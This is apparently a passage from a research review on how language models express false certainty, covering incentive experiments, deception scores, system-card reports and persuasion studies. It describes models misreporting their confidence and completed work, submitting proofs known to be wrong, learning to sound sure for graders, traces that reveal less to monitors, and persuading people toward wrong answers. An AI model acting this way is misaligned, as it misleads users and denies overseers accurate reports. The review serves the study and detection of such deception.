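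In a second experiment, the same model answered real maths questions and estimated its chance of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 0.822 and its accuracy was 0.726, a difference of 0.096. Inside the game, the difference doubled to 0.192. This is weaker evidence because it compares confidence with accuracy instead of belief, and worse answers would also widen the difference. The two prompts also differed in much more than the reward.

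Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found no such response when they varied the penalty for errors. Models gained one point for a right answer, lost λ points for a wrong one and scored zero for declining. Answering is worthwhile only if confidence is at least

λ ÷ (1 + λ)

which is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when it is 100. As λ rose from 0.1 to 100, stated confidence hardly changed. An honest speaker should behave this way, since a penalty doesn't make an answer any more or less likely to be right. But the models also kept answering. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, and its decisions matched that confidence only 26% of the time.

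These results don't conflict with those of the hiring game, because Wang and colleagues never rewarded models for sounding sure or told them to be strategic. But their experiment shows that a model can ignore a large and explicit incentive, so a judge cannot assume that an overconfident model is responding to an incentive.

### Evidence that the model knew

A response to incentives doesn't show that the model knew its report was wrong. Four other kinds of evidence can help show whether it did, but each has a weakness.

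A reasoning trace may include a remark about appearances, such as that the customer will leave if the reply sounds unsure. Such a remark is good evidence against honest error if nothing in the prompt asked for it. In the hiring game, the model chose the report with the higher expected payoff 95% of the time when the two payoffs differed. Its payoff calculations are weaker evidence, because the prompt asked for them.

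An auditor could look inside the model for an activation feature that accompanies concealment in unrelated situations. A feature found only in models instructed to lie might detect obedience instead. If the model in the invented example is deceiving, the feature should be more active in the rewarded condition, and suppressing it should bring stated confidence back from 0.90 towards 0.65 while the model's own confidence stays at 0.62. If the components from *Wired for Overconfidence* were equally active in both conditions and accounted for the stated 0.90, habit would be a better explanation than deception.

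The model's actions may also fit its hidden belief better than its stated one. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and declining scores zero, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model that says "90%" and then declines is acting more like one that is 62% sure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* supports using such choices as evidence, since GPT-4o declined more often when it was less confident. But *Nudgeability* (2026) found that adding confident or doubtful language to the prompt changed how often models answered rather than delegated, by more than 60 percentage points in the largest cases. An auditor should therefore offer the choice in a conversation that doesn't include the model's earlier expressions of confidence or doubt.

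Finally, the lower confidence should persist in a new conversation without the original instruction. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) takes an answer that a model gave under some instruction, shows it to the same model without the instruction, and asks how likely it is to be correct. If the model still rates it low, the instruction did not cause the low rating. However, *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that models were less confident, on average, in the same partial reasoning when the context was plain than when it included additional material. Part of a drop from 0.90 to 0.62, for example, could come from the shorter prompt, so the new conversation should include neutral text of similar length.

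### The action-belief gap

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B, act on the confidence they appear to have. The researchers estimated confidence from token probabilities, from stated percentages or by resampling, depending on the experiment. They then observed the models in three situations.

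**Betting.** The models first estimated the chances of 366 future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then saw a market probability for each event and bet up to $100. For a bettor with logarithmic utility who thinks an event more likely than the market does, the best stake is

(own probability − market probability) ÷ (1 − market probability)

as a share of the money available. With an own probability of 0.554 and a market probability of 0.454, this is 18.3%. No model bet on the side its estimate favoured more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. Most models handled a practice bet on a fair coin well.

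The models answered 400 trivia questions. In a separate conversation, they could use a reliable search tool but were told to use it only if unsure. Pal and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and measured whether models searched less as confidence rose, on a scale from −1 to +1. This did not require them to assume a correct threshold for searching. Most scores were positive but moderate, and two combinations of model and estimation method scored about zero.

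After a model answered, the researchers challenged it with a message like "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On the same scale, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44.

None of this rules out honest error. When the models placed their bets, they had a market price and room to reason, which they lacked when they made some of the estimates, so they may have sincerely reached a different estimate. Their bets went the same way under two different betting goals about 90% of the time, which is consistent with a stable second estimate. Some models may also have confused "likely" with "underpriced". If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 70%, it should bet against the event, even though the event is more likely than not. The coin toss could not reveal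 this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

Measurement error is another possible explanation. On one set of factual questions, Llama's response to challenges scored +0.64 when Pal and colleagues estimated its confidence by resampling and −0.89 when they used token probabilities, although its behaviour was the same in both cases. They accept that their methods may miss the belief a model acts on, or that the model may have no fixed belief at all.

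The experiments also never varied what a model would gain by misleading anyone. Models' actions often depart from their estimated confidence even when there is no apparent motive, so a single bet against a stated belief is weak evidence of deception. An auditor should check whether the mismatch grows when the model has an incentive to mislead.

### Contact Searching Questions

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* makes a bolder claim, that models deceive even when nobody gives them a reason to. It tested 16 models on logic puzzles about who can contact whom. A person can also reach anyone their contacts can reach, and any contact that doesn't follow from the listed facts is impossible. In one example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. Lucy cannot reach Alice, because nothing connects Brandon to Anna.

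The puzzles involved 3 to 80 people. Some chains were complete and others had one missing link. After each broken chain, the researchers asked about a shorter stretch, usually half as long, that contained the same missing link. They treated the first answer as what the model expresses and the second as what it believes. They also asked reversed questions ("whether A cannot contact B") to cancel out any preference for "yes" or "no".

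The *deceptive intention score* ρ measures whether a model favours one kind of conclusion:

ρ = ½ × log(R × R′)

R is the model's accuracy on complete chains divided by its accuracy on broken ones, and R′ is the same ratio for the reversed questions. A positive score means the model tends to invent links, and a negative score means it tends to overlook them. The *deceptive behavior score* δ measures contradiction:

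δ = √(D × D′)

D is the share of broken chains where the model got the long question wrong and the short one right, and D′ is the same share for the reversed questions.

The study acknowledges that each score can be high without deception. A model with a consistent false belief can have a high ρ, and one that guesses can have a high δ. For example, tossing a coin for every answer would give a ρ of 0 and a δ of 0.25. The study therefore takes high values of both as strong evidence of deception. For most models, both scores rose as the puzzles got longer, and models with a high δ also tended to have a ρ far from zero.

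But a model can score high on both ρ and δ without any deception. Suppose a model often loses track of long chains and assumes they are complete, so it treats 80% of them as complete whether they are or not. It also solves every short puzzle. Its accuracy on long chains is then 80% when they are complete and 20% when they are broken. With natural logarithms, ρ is log(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.39, and δ is 0.8. Both scores are high because the model uses a bad shortcut on hard problems that it doesn't need on easy ones.

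Several of the study's results fit this explanation. Contradictions became more common as the questions got harder, and repeating the question produced fewer of them than asking an easier one. The researchers also tried a prompt in which the user said "My strong intuition is that a logical path *does* exist". This gave GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B an incentive to agree and shifted ρ towards inventing links, but it barely changed δ, the score meant to show that a model knows its answer is false.

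The reasoning traces contain no stated intention to deceive. In one, Qwen3-235B included a nonexistent link in a long list of true ones, then solved the shorter puzzle correctly using about six times as much text. The smaller Qwen3-30B claimed to have "checked all possible paths" when its trace had not mentioned everyone. The claim was false, but the phrase may just be a habitual way to end an argument. The study links deception to unusually short reasoning in the larger model and unusually long reasoning in the smaller one, so trace length is a poor indicator of deception.

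Together, the two scores rule out a fixed false belief and purely random guessing, but not overload combined with a default answer. The models also didn't state how confident they were, so the experiment can show that their answers were inconsistent but can't directly show that they misreported their confidence.

### Four grades of misreport

A judge can match the verdict to the evidence instead of choosing only between "deceptive" and "innocent".

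| Verdict | Evidence it requires | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Stated confidence doesn't match how often the claims are true | The model may believe exactly what it says |
| Unfaithful report | Stated confidence lies outside the range of own-confidence estimates, even when the prompt is reworded | Poor access, habit or role-play |
| Incentive-sensitive misreport | The gap changes with the incentive while own confidence doesn't, and irrelevant changes to the prompt have no such effect | A learned response to cues, without access to the right figure, or role-play |
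| Knowing misreport | In addition, the model had the better figure available, and the listener had no reason to think it was playing a role | The statement may mislead without being a lie, depending on its wording |

When estimates of the AI's own confidence disagree too widely, the verdict on anything beyond miscalibration should be "unknown". The grades also don't rank answers by harm, since a sincere but badly calibrated medical answer can do more damage than a knowing exaggeration about a jacket.

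The invented example, in which stated confidence rises from 65% to 90%, reaches the third grade if the control conditions don't explain the rise. It would reach the fourth if the model also declined bets that are only worth taking when the chance of being right is above 75%, and stated about 62% confidence in a fresh conversation of similar length. The third grade could be enough for someone who, like Krstić, defines deception by its function, provided that the response became common because it misled people.

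Zhang and colleagues' weak correlations suggest that unfaithful reports are common, although token probabilities are an imperfect guide to belief. The betting and contact puzzles don't establish an incentive-sensitive misreport, because neither shows stated confidence changing with a reward while belief stays fixed. The hiring game does establish one, and the model had the true odds in its prompt. That case falls short of the fourth grade only because the model was told to be strategic. Replacing that instruction with a commission and a real customer's question would make the game a much stronger test.

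## False certainty used to appear competent

A model can benefit from sounding certain even when it isn't trying to sell something or win an argument. Graders in training often can't check its answers, and neither can many users, so both may mistake confidence for competence. Studies that collect only a model's answers can't show that it overstates its confidence for this reason, because they lack evidence of what it believed.

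### Wrong answers that sound sure

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) preregistered their hypotheses and then asked five open models 142 factual questions. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, but the raters counted only wording like "I think" or "might" as a hedge. Plain statements and words such as "likely" went into a middle category, which held 73.2% of the wrong answers. Only 2.1% used wording as strong as "definitely". The models hedged more often when they were wrong (24.7%) than when they were right (11.1%), but their wording was only slightly better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5).

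Each question also had a version with a crucial detail missing, so one about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the full questions. Yet their wrong answers contained hedges about as often as they did for the full questions (27.3% compared with 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption.

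A model would probably be less sure about a chief nobody has named, so this result hints that wording does not reflect confidence. But Sadi and colleagues had no estimate of the models' own confidence. The service that ran the models returned no token probabilities, and the researchers dropped a planned test that would have repeated the questions. A model could have settled on one particular chief and believed its answer. The models were also told to answer concisely, which discourages hedging. Unhedged answers were wrong 40.2% of the time, which supports only a verdict of miscalibration, the lowest of the four grades.

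Mason and Anand (2026) found in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* that four small models reported the most confidence when they were making things up. Some questions were about invented syndromes or conference talks that never took place. Stated confidence separated correct answers from fabrications with an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

Mason and Anand also measured the entropy of the models' token probabilities, which separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. Higher entropy for fabrications would suggest that the models misreported their confidence, because they sounded more certain while being internally less certain. Lower entropy would mean that their stated confidence matched the internal signal, as it would in an honest error. However, one chart's caption in the paper reports high entropy for fabrications and another's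 reports low entropy. The paper is clearer about invented citations, which the models produced with low entropy, and this again indicates miscalibration.

### Replies that contradict the reasoning

System cards, the reports that developers publish on their models' safety tests, contain more direct evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a reply to the user that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition is close to a belief-relative standard, because it compares the reply with the model's reasoning instead of with the facts. It is also broader than false certainty, since it covers false claims about what the model did.

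OpenAI tested the reasoning version of GPT-5 and its predecessor, o3, on tasks that they could not properly complete.

| Test | What was wrong with the task | Deceptive replies, o3 | Deceptive replies, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing image | The question was about an image that OpenAI had removed | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools | The tools the model needed to look things up did not work | 61% | 11% |
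| Coding | Something the model could not fix, such as missing network access, blocked the work | 47% | 17% |

Suppose a user asks what value a chart shows for 2019, but the chart is missing and the model replies "42". Without the chart, the model has little basis for certainty. If its reasoning trace notes that the chart is missing, the reply is an unfaithful report, and the model had the information to give a better one. If the trace never mentions the problem, the model may not have detected it. The published rates don't separate these cases. Under OpenAI's definition, many of the replies can reasonably be called unfaithful reports, but the tests can't support a higher grade because they did not vary the models' incentives.

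The large improvements also warrant caution, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar tasks. The company disabled tools, removed content from users' requests and set impossible coding problems, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the work. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader test that includes unanswerable and badly posed questions. GPT-5 declined 53% of the time when it should have, compared with 44% for o3.

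OpenAI also used another model to look for deception in the reasoning traces of conversations representative of real ChatGPT use. This monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's. On a separate set of deceptive and honest conversations, 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall). If both figures carried over to real use, the true rate for GPT-5 would be

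2.1% × 0.81 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 2.0%

They may not carry over, because false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when deception is rarer. If the monitor still caught 84% of deceptive replies but also flagged 1% of honest ones, and it flagged 2.1% of replies in total, then about 1.3% of replies would be deceptive and nearly half of the flags would be false alarms.

These totals also cover much more than confidence. In one category, GPT-5 left out sources despite an instruction to cite them, often because it had no relevant source. So the totals are not rates of false certainty, and how a flagged reply should be judged depends on what its trace contains.

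### The record in 2026

Before releasing its later models, OpenAI has simulated their use to estimate how often they would deceive. It takes past conversations, has the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and uses another model to label the results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that this gives informative estimates of how often models misbehave once released, even when the conversations come from public collections. Outside researchers could therefore run similar checks. OpenAI tested the method on about 100,000 public conversations with five models, from o3 to GPT-5.4.

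The results from the first half of 2026 were mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) concludes that the model was unlikely to bring very large increases in misbehaviour, including deception. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 in some categories and worse in others. Fabricated facts appeared to increase, though OpenAI thinks its process for removing personal details from the conversations may have caused false positives.

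OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a category for "concealed uncertainty", which is closer to the subject of this section. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misreport completed work about 30% less often. The 10% figure is weak evidence of progress. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one category in ten would appear to change by chance. OpenAI's simulated rates for GPT-5.5 also typically differed from the rates in real use by a factor of 1.5. Comparing two simulations should cancel some of that error, but perhaps not all.

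During OpenAI's own use of the model, GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation. According to the monitor's summary, the model "knew it had not". If so, it knowingly made a false claim that made the work look more reliable than it was. But according to the same summary, when someone challenged the claim, the model "found" that its script had simply inserted the expected result, which could mean that it discovered the problem only then. To determine which happened, an auditor should read the original trace instead of relying on another model's summary of what GPT-5.6 Sol knew.

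OpenAI also describes what models wrote in their traces when tools failed or a coding task was impossible. GPT-5.5 often wrote that it would answer as though it had made the requested changes. This is direct evidence that it knew its reply was misleading, which the fourth grade, a knowing misreport, requires. The third grade also requires evidence about incentives, and nobody varied what GPT-5.5 stood to gain. The trace cannot show that the model misled the user to appear competent, so on a strict reading the verdict remains "unfaithful report".

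GPT-5.6 Sol behaved differently in the same tests. In its trace, the model recognised that the tools were unavailable, but often treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it. It then sometimes presented unverified work as complete in its reply. A monitor that read only the trace missed these cases because only the reply was misleading. This mismatch is enough to make the report unfaithful, but the model had planned to disclose the problem, so the overstatement may have come from a habit of writing confident summaries.

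OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra overclaimed less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in two tests. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because they encourage misleading claims, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such behaviour.

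In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, a monitor raised low-severity flags on 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, but OpenAI gives overstated confidence and exaggerated success as typical examples. Astra was also flagged less often than Sol for concealing uncertainty.

Part of that fall could be because Astra's traces reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A monitor that looks for contradictions between trace and reply will find fewer if the model stops writing down its doubts, even if its replies are just as misleading. The coding and search tests are better evidence of improvement because they assess the model's final message to the user. Astra's traces also showed signs of test awareness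 more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did (9.6% of simulated tasks against 2.8%), so it may be less candid in ordinary use than these results suggest.

Anthropic's 2026 system cards also describe its models presenting guesses as facts, and an early snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview submitting proofs it knew were incorrect. The proofs are the stronger evidence. Submitting a proof normally implies believing it is valid, so a model that has already recognised the flaw is misreporting its confidence. As with GPT-5.5, this knowledge would meet the fourth grade's extra requirement, but the motive would still need to be tested. A guess presented as a fact is an unfaithful report if the model recognised it as a guess, but otherwise may be an honest error.

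### How training can reward false certainty

Training with rewards can, in two steps, make a model sound overconfident. The model first learns to guess instead of saying "I don't know", and then learns to leave out the hedge that would show it is guessing.

The first step can come from scoring only accuracy. Sadi and colleagues attribute this argument to a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Kalai and colleagues. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point and that "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A model that is 30% confident in its best guess has an expected score of

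0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

so guessing is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer costs a point instead, the expected score becomes

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4

and "I don't know" is better. A small penalty is not enough to change the result.

| Score for a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess at 30% confidence | Score for "I don't know" | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | Guess |
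| −0.25 | 0.125 | 0 | Guess |
| −1 | −0.40 | 0 | "I don't know" |

At this level of confidence, guessing lowers the expected score when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 3/7 of a point, or about 0.43. The penalty must be larger to deter a more confident model.

This explains why a model guesses but not why it conceals that it is guessing. A scorer that checks only whether a date is right gives "It was 1912" and "At a guess, 1912" the same score. The concealment requires something that favours confident wording, such as graders who like it.

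Suppose that a grader adds b points for a confident tone and takes off p points on noticing that a confident answer is wrong. The grader notices a fraction q of such errors. A model whose confidence is c then gains on average by sounding sure whenever

b > (1 − c) × q × p

If b is 0.4, p is 2 and the grader catches every error, sounding sure raises the model's expected score only when the model is more than 80% confident. If the grader catches a quarter of the errors, that threshold falls to 20%, and if it catches none, sounding sure always raises the expected score. A mild preference for confident answers that may do little damage when graders check carefully can therefore do a great deal when they can't.

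Mason and Anand prove a related result about answers that are impractical to check. In their example, a user asks what a Dr. Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study of mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, the model should report its conclusion, and if not, it should decline. But a grader who cannot check sees the same plausible answer in both cases and gives it the same reward. Training on such rewards cannot teach the model to answer in one case and decline in the other. The theorem doesn't determine which response the model will learn to give. Mason and Anand think that models tend to learn to invent answers because graders usually prefer a plausible answer to none.

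The proof assumes that the grader cannot check the answer. A developer can avoid this by training on questions whose answers it already knows, including questions about studies it has invented. The result therefore doesn't rule out training a model to be honest about such questions. But Friedl and colleagues' argument about agents that imitate their evaluators suggests that the model could still fail on questions unlike those in its training.

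Rewards can also remove doubt from a model's replies while leaving it in the reasoning traces. If the grader sees only the reply, a model may lose points for listing three possible answers there, but not for listing them in its trace. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the content of its traces. OpenAI warned in its GPT-5 card that a model may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders even when its reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful attempts earn high rewards.

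A model trained in this way need not plan to impress anyone. Whether its confident wording is deceptive on Krstić's functional account depends on why graders rewarded it. A developer could test this by giving some graders the correct answers. If those graders still preferred the confident version of a wrong answer, they would be rewarding its style. If they no longer preferred it, the graders without the correct answers had probably rewarded the wording because it made wrong answers seem right.

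### Testing the explanation

OpenAI's training of GPT-5 provides some support for this account. The company rewarded the model for admitting failure, and GPT-5 then misled users much less often than o3 did on similar tasks. But the two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the new rewards. Even if the new rewards helped, earlier rewards may not have caused the problem, because rewarding candour could also reduce a habit that the model had picked up from human writing.

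Sadi and colleagues' results only partly fit the idea that training rewards guessing over abstaining. If it does, models should usually guess when a question lacks a crucial detail, and they did so about two thirds of the time. The remaining third is harder to explain by accuracy scoring alone, because a model that asks for clarification gets no credit when only right answers count. The models may also have had training that rewarded clarifying questions. The study did not compare models trained in different ways, so it can't separate these influences.

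Mason and Anand report that both base models, which have learned only to continue text, and versions trained to follow instructions tended to be most confident about their fabrications. If so, later rewards based on graders' preferences may strengthen this tendency but cannot be its only source. The tendency may also arise because fluent invention resembles the confident prose in the original training text. However, Mason and Anand give no figures comparing the two kinds of model, and their main experiments used only instruction-trained models.

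Incentives during training can also affect models differently from incentives stated in a prompt. Wang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence hardly changed when the prompt raised the penalty for errors. This makes it less likely that those models were calculating how sure to sound on each question. The training account could still be right, since a habit learned over many rewarded answers could persist when a new prompt changes the rules.

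A more direct experiment would train copies of one model on the same questions with different graders. One group of graders would favour confident wording, another would ignore it, and a third would penalise confident errors. The researchers would estimate each copy's own confidence by resampling and compare it with the confidence expressed in its replies. If copies trained with the first group sounded surer while their own confidence stayed the same, the graders' preference would have caused the false certainty. The researchers could also vary how many errors the graders could detect, to test whether the copies had learned to sound sure mainly where graders were unlikely to catch their errors.

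## False certainty used to persuade

A shopping assistant that calls a jacket "definitely" waterproof may be hiding a guess, but it may also be trying to make a sale. The second case counts as persuasion through false certainty only if the assistant expresses more confidence than it has and this makes the customer more likely to agree. Most experiments measure only one of these conditions.

### Certainty and persuasion in a paid quiz

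In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for right answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either a human persuader, who earned money for persuading them, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The persuader had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

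| Quiz taker's partner | Accuracy when the partner argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% right. Those who talked to Claude got almost the same share right, about 69%, when averaged across persuasion towards right and wrong answers. Persuasion towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when Claude did it and by 7.8 when a person did. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones.

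To find out why Claude did better than the human persuaders, Liu, Salvi and colleagues counted words in the chats. They counted hedges, "boosters" such as "deeply", and "maximizers" such as "completely" and "totally", which mark the extreme end of a scale. A type of word can help explain Claude's advantage only if Claude used it at a different rate and if that rate predicted how often quiz takers gave the persuader's answer. The estimated contribution is the product of the two:

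contribution = difference in use × change in compliance per unit of use

For maximizers this is 0.15 × 10.4, or roughly 1.5 percentage points. In an analysis of all the measures together, including length and emotional tone, maximizers accounted for 1.4 points of the total 7.9-point advantage, and no other measure made a clear contribution. Claude also hedged less than the human persuaders, but hedging didn't predict whether people were persuaded.

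This modestly supports the idea that conviction persuades. Nobody varied the words while keeping the argument the same, and a word count includes "completely" whether it appears in "completely certain" or "completely different". Claude also wrote about 70 words per chat, compared with 14 for the human persuaders. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude did but was less persuasive overall.

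The effect also weakened when Claude argued for wrong answers, with compliance falling by about 1.6 points with each further question. There was no clear fall when it argued for right ones. Among quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, compliance with Claude then fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. People who know enough to catch a confident falsehood seem to trust the model less afterwards, but someone asking about an unfamiliar subject would get no such warning.

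Claude's instructions told it when to steer people towards a wrong answer, so it presumably had little confidence in those answers, but the researchers didn't measure its confidence.

### Rating truth and defensibility separately

*Confidently Deceptive* asks models to rate each answer they give in two ways. The first rating, called belief, is how likely the answer is to be factually correct. The second, called commitment, is how confidently the model could defend the answer if challenged, judged by coherence and persuasiveness rather than truth. Both ratings use a ten-step scale, with each step scored at the midpoint of its tenth of the range from 0 to 1, so "Almost certainly incorrect" counts as 0.05 and "Fully committed defense" as 0.95.

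The main experiment used three open models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, and three sets of questions. ThoughtCrime offers a choice between an ethical and an unethical action, DeceptionBench gives the model a role with a motive to mislead, and MASK pressures the model to contradict its beliefs. A monitor, GPT-5-Nano, read each reasoning trace and answer without seeing the ratings, and flagged answers that tried to mislead someone.

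Models answered under five different *system prompts*, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before a conversation begins. These are Qwen's results on ThoughtCrime:

| System prompt | Answers flagged as deceptive | Commitment minus belief |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral: reason to an answer | 0% | −0.06 |
| Persuasive: give the correct answer as persuasively as possible | 0% | −0.01 |
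| Plain falsehood: give an incorrect answer and state it plainly | 89% | +0.23 |
| Credible falsehood: give an incorrect answer that appears honest | 73% | +0.36 |
| Inflated falsehood: the same, with maximum certainty | 64% | +0.80 |

When the prompt for a credible falsehood also required maximum certainty, Qwen's commitment rose from 0.438 to 0.850, while its belief fell from 0.073 to 0.054. Commitment rose in all nine combinations of model and question set, and belief never changed by more than 0.035. The differences for the three falsehood prompts cover only flagged answers.

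Part of that rise probably comes from the model following instructions. The prompt for inflated falsehoods included the instruction to "report the highest confidence category you can justify", and the answer form labelled the commitment rating "Confidence" and the belief rating "Truth Confidence". A model that followed the instruction literally could therefore raise its commitment rating without changing its belief rating.

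Comparing plain with credible falsehoods avoids this problem because neither prompt mentions the ratings. Commitment rose in eight of nine comparisons, by 0.20 to 0.26 for GPT-OSS and 0.06 to 0.14 for Qwen, while belief again hardly changed. GLM's commitment changed little. A request to appear honest can make a model more ready to defend a falsehood, but the effect is much smaller than in the headline figures.

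ThoughtCrime is also an odd test of belief in a falsehood, because its "factually incorrect" answer is an unethical choice. In one scenario, a doctor can save only one of two patients. Qwen chose a famous scientist over a convicted criminal and rated this choice "Almost certainly incorrect". MASK deals with factual claims, so it is more relevant to false certainty. On MASK, the demand for maximum certainty raised Qwen's commitment to flagged answers from 0.436 to 0.700, while its belief stayed near 0.07.

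### Deception that the system prompt did not request

The neutral and persuasive prompts don't ask for falsehoods, but the monitor still flagged about half of Qwen's and GLM's answers on DeceptionBench and about a quarter on MASK. The study calls this emergent deception. That term overstates how spontaneous the deception is, because the scenarios often ask for it. In one, the model plays a seller of counterfeit fashion and is asked how it will make customers believe an item is authentic.

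The average ratings under the neutral prompt were as follows:

| Model and question set | Commitment, flagged | Belief, flagged | Commitment, not flagged | Belief, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Qwen, MASK | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| GLM, MASK | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Commitment exceeded belief in the flagged answers and was lower than belief in the others. But commitment didn't rise when the models misled. They rated deceptive answers as harder to defend than honest ones, and commitment exceeded belief only because belief fell further.

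DeepSeek-R1 showed the same reversal, clearly on MASK and barely on DeceptionBench. GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced too few usable deceptive answers to determine whether they show it too, and the results from those few were mixed.

Belief ratings stayed low when the models judged the same answers in a fresh conversation without the system prompt. Qwen and GLM gave their flagged answers from the neutral condition an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for unflagged ones. Qwen's P(True) was consistent with these ratings, but GLM's stayed between 0.57 and 0.89 on flagged answers that GLM had rated much less likely to be true. The evidence that the model doubted its answers is therefore stronger for Qwen than for GLM.

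### What readers heard

Both ratings are self-reports, and commitment differs from stated confidence. A barrister can be sure of defending a case well and still sound measured. The researchers asked students to rate how confident 231 answers sounded. The students' ratings had a correlation of only 0.32 with the models' own commitment ratings, so commitment accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how confident the answers sounded.

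Those ratings may include the study's most direct evidence of false certainty. On a ten-point scale, answers that the students judged deceptive sounded almost as confident as the others (7.4 versus 7.9). If the models believed these answers as little as they believed the ones the monitor flagged, the answers sounded much more confident than the models reported being. The study doesn't compare how confident each answer sounded with how confident the model reported being in it.

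In another test, students saw two deceptive answers to the same question and chose the one more likely to influence their own thinking or decision. They picked the answer with the higher commitment rating in 37 of 47 choices, which the study reports as 78%. Because there were so few choices, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 64% to 89%. One answer in each pair came from the original Qwen and the other from a retrained version, so the two also differed in wording and content. In one pair, the preferred answer had a more assertive tone but also a clearer justification. The result shows that answers with higher commitment ratings tended to be more persuasive, but not whether their certainty was the cause.

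### Training that raised commitment but not belief

The researchers retrained Qwen on about 22,000 ThoughtCrime scenarios, each paired with the unethical answer. The examples contained no confidence ratings and no instruction to deceive. Even so, with the neutral prompt, Qwen's average commitment rose by about 0.10 on both DeceptionBench and MASK, neither of which was used in training, while its belief didn't change.

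The shift is clearer on questions that both versions answered deceptively. The share of answers with commitment of at least 0.85 rose from 5% to 40% on DeceptionBench and from 8% to 37% on MASK. Commitment can therefore grow even when training doesn't directly reward confident answers.

The researchers then showed each version two of its own answers, one flagged and one not, and asked which it would be more likely to write. On DeceptionBench, the original Qwen chose the flagged answer 31% of the time and the retrained one 74%. Yet when asked to judge flagged answers one at a time, the original called 95% of them deceptive and the retrained version 99%.

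A model can recognise deception afterwards without having recognised it while writing. Probes of Qwen and GPT-OSS could pick out deceptive answers from the models' activations when the models were judging the answers, but the same probes did no better than random directions when the models were writing. These results therefore don't show that a model knowingly misreported, which would require it to have had the better figure available when it answered.

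### Detecting deception by asking about belief

A low belief rating was a useful warning sign. Under the neutral and persuasive prompts, it separated Qwen's flagged answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.884 on DeceptionBench (0.89 in the study's abstract) and 0.864 on MASK. The scores for GLM were 0.716 and 0.825. Commitment and the difference between commitment and belief both did worse in every case. An auditor who only wants to catch deceptive answers can ask how likely the answer is to be true and skip the question about defending it.

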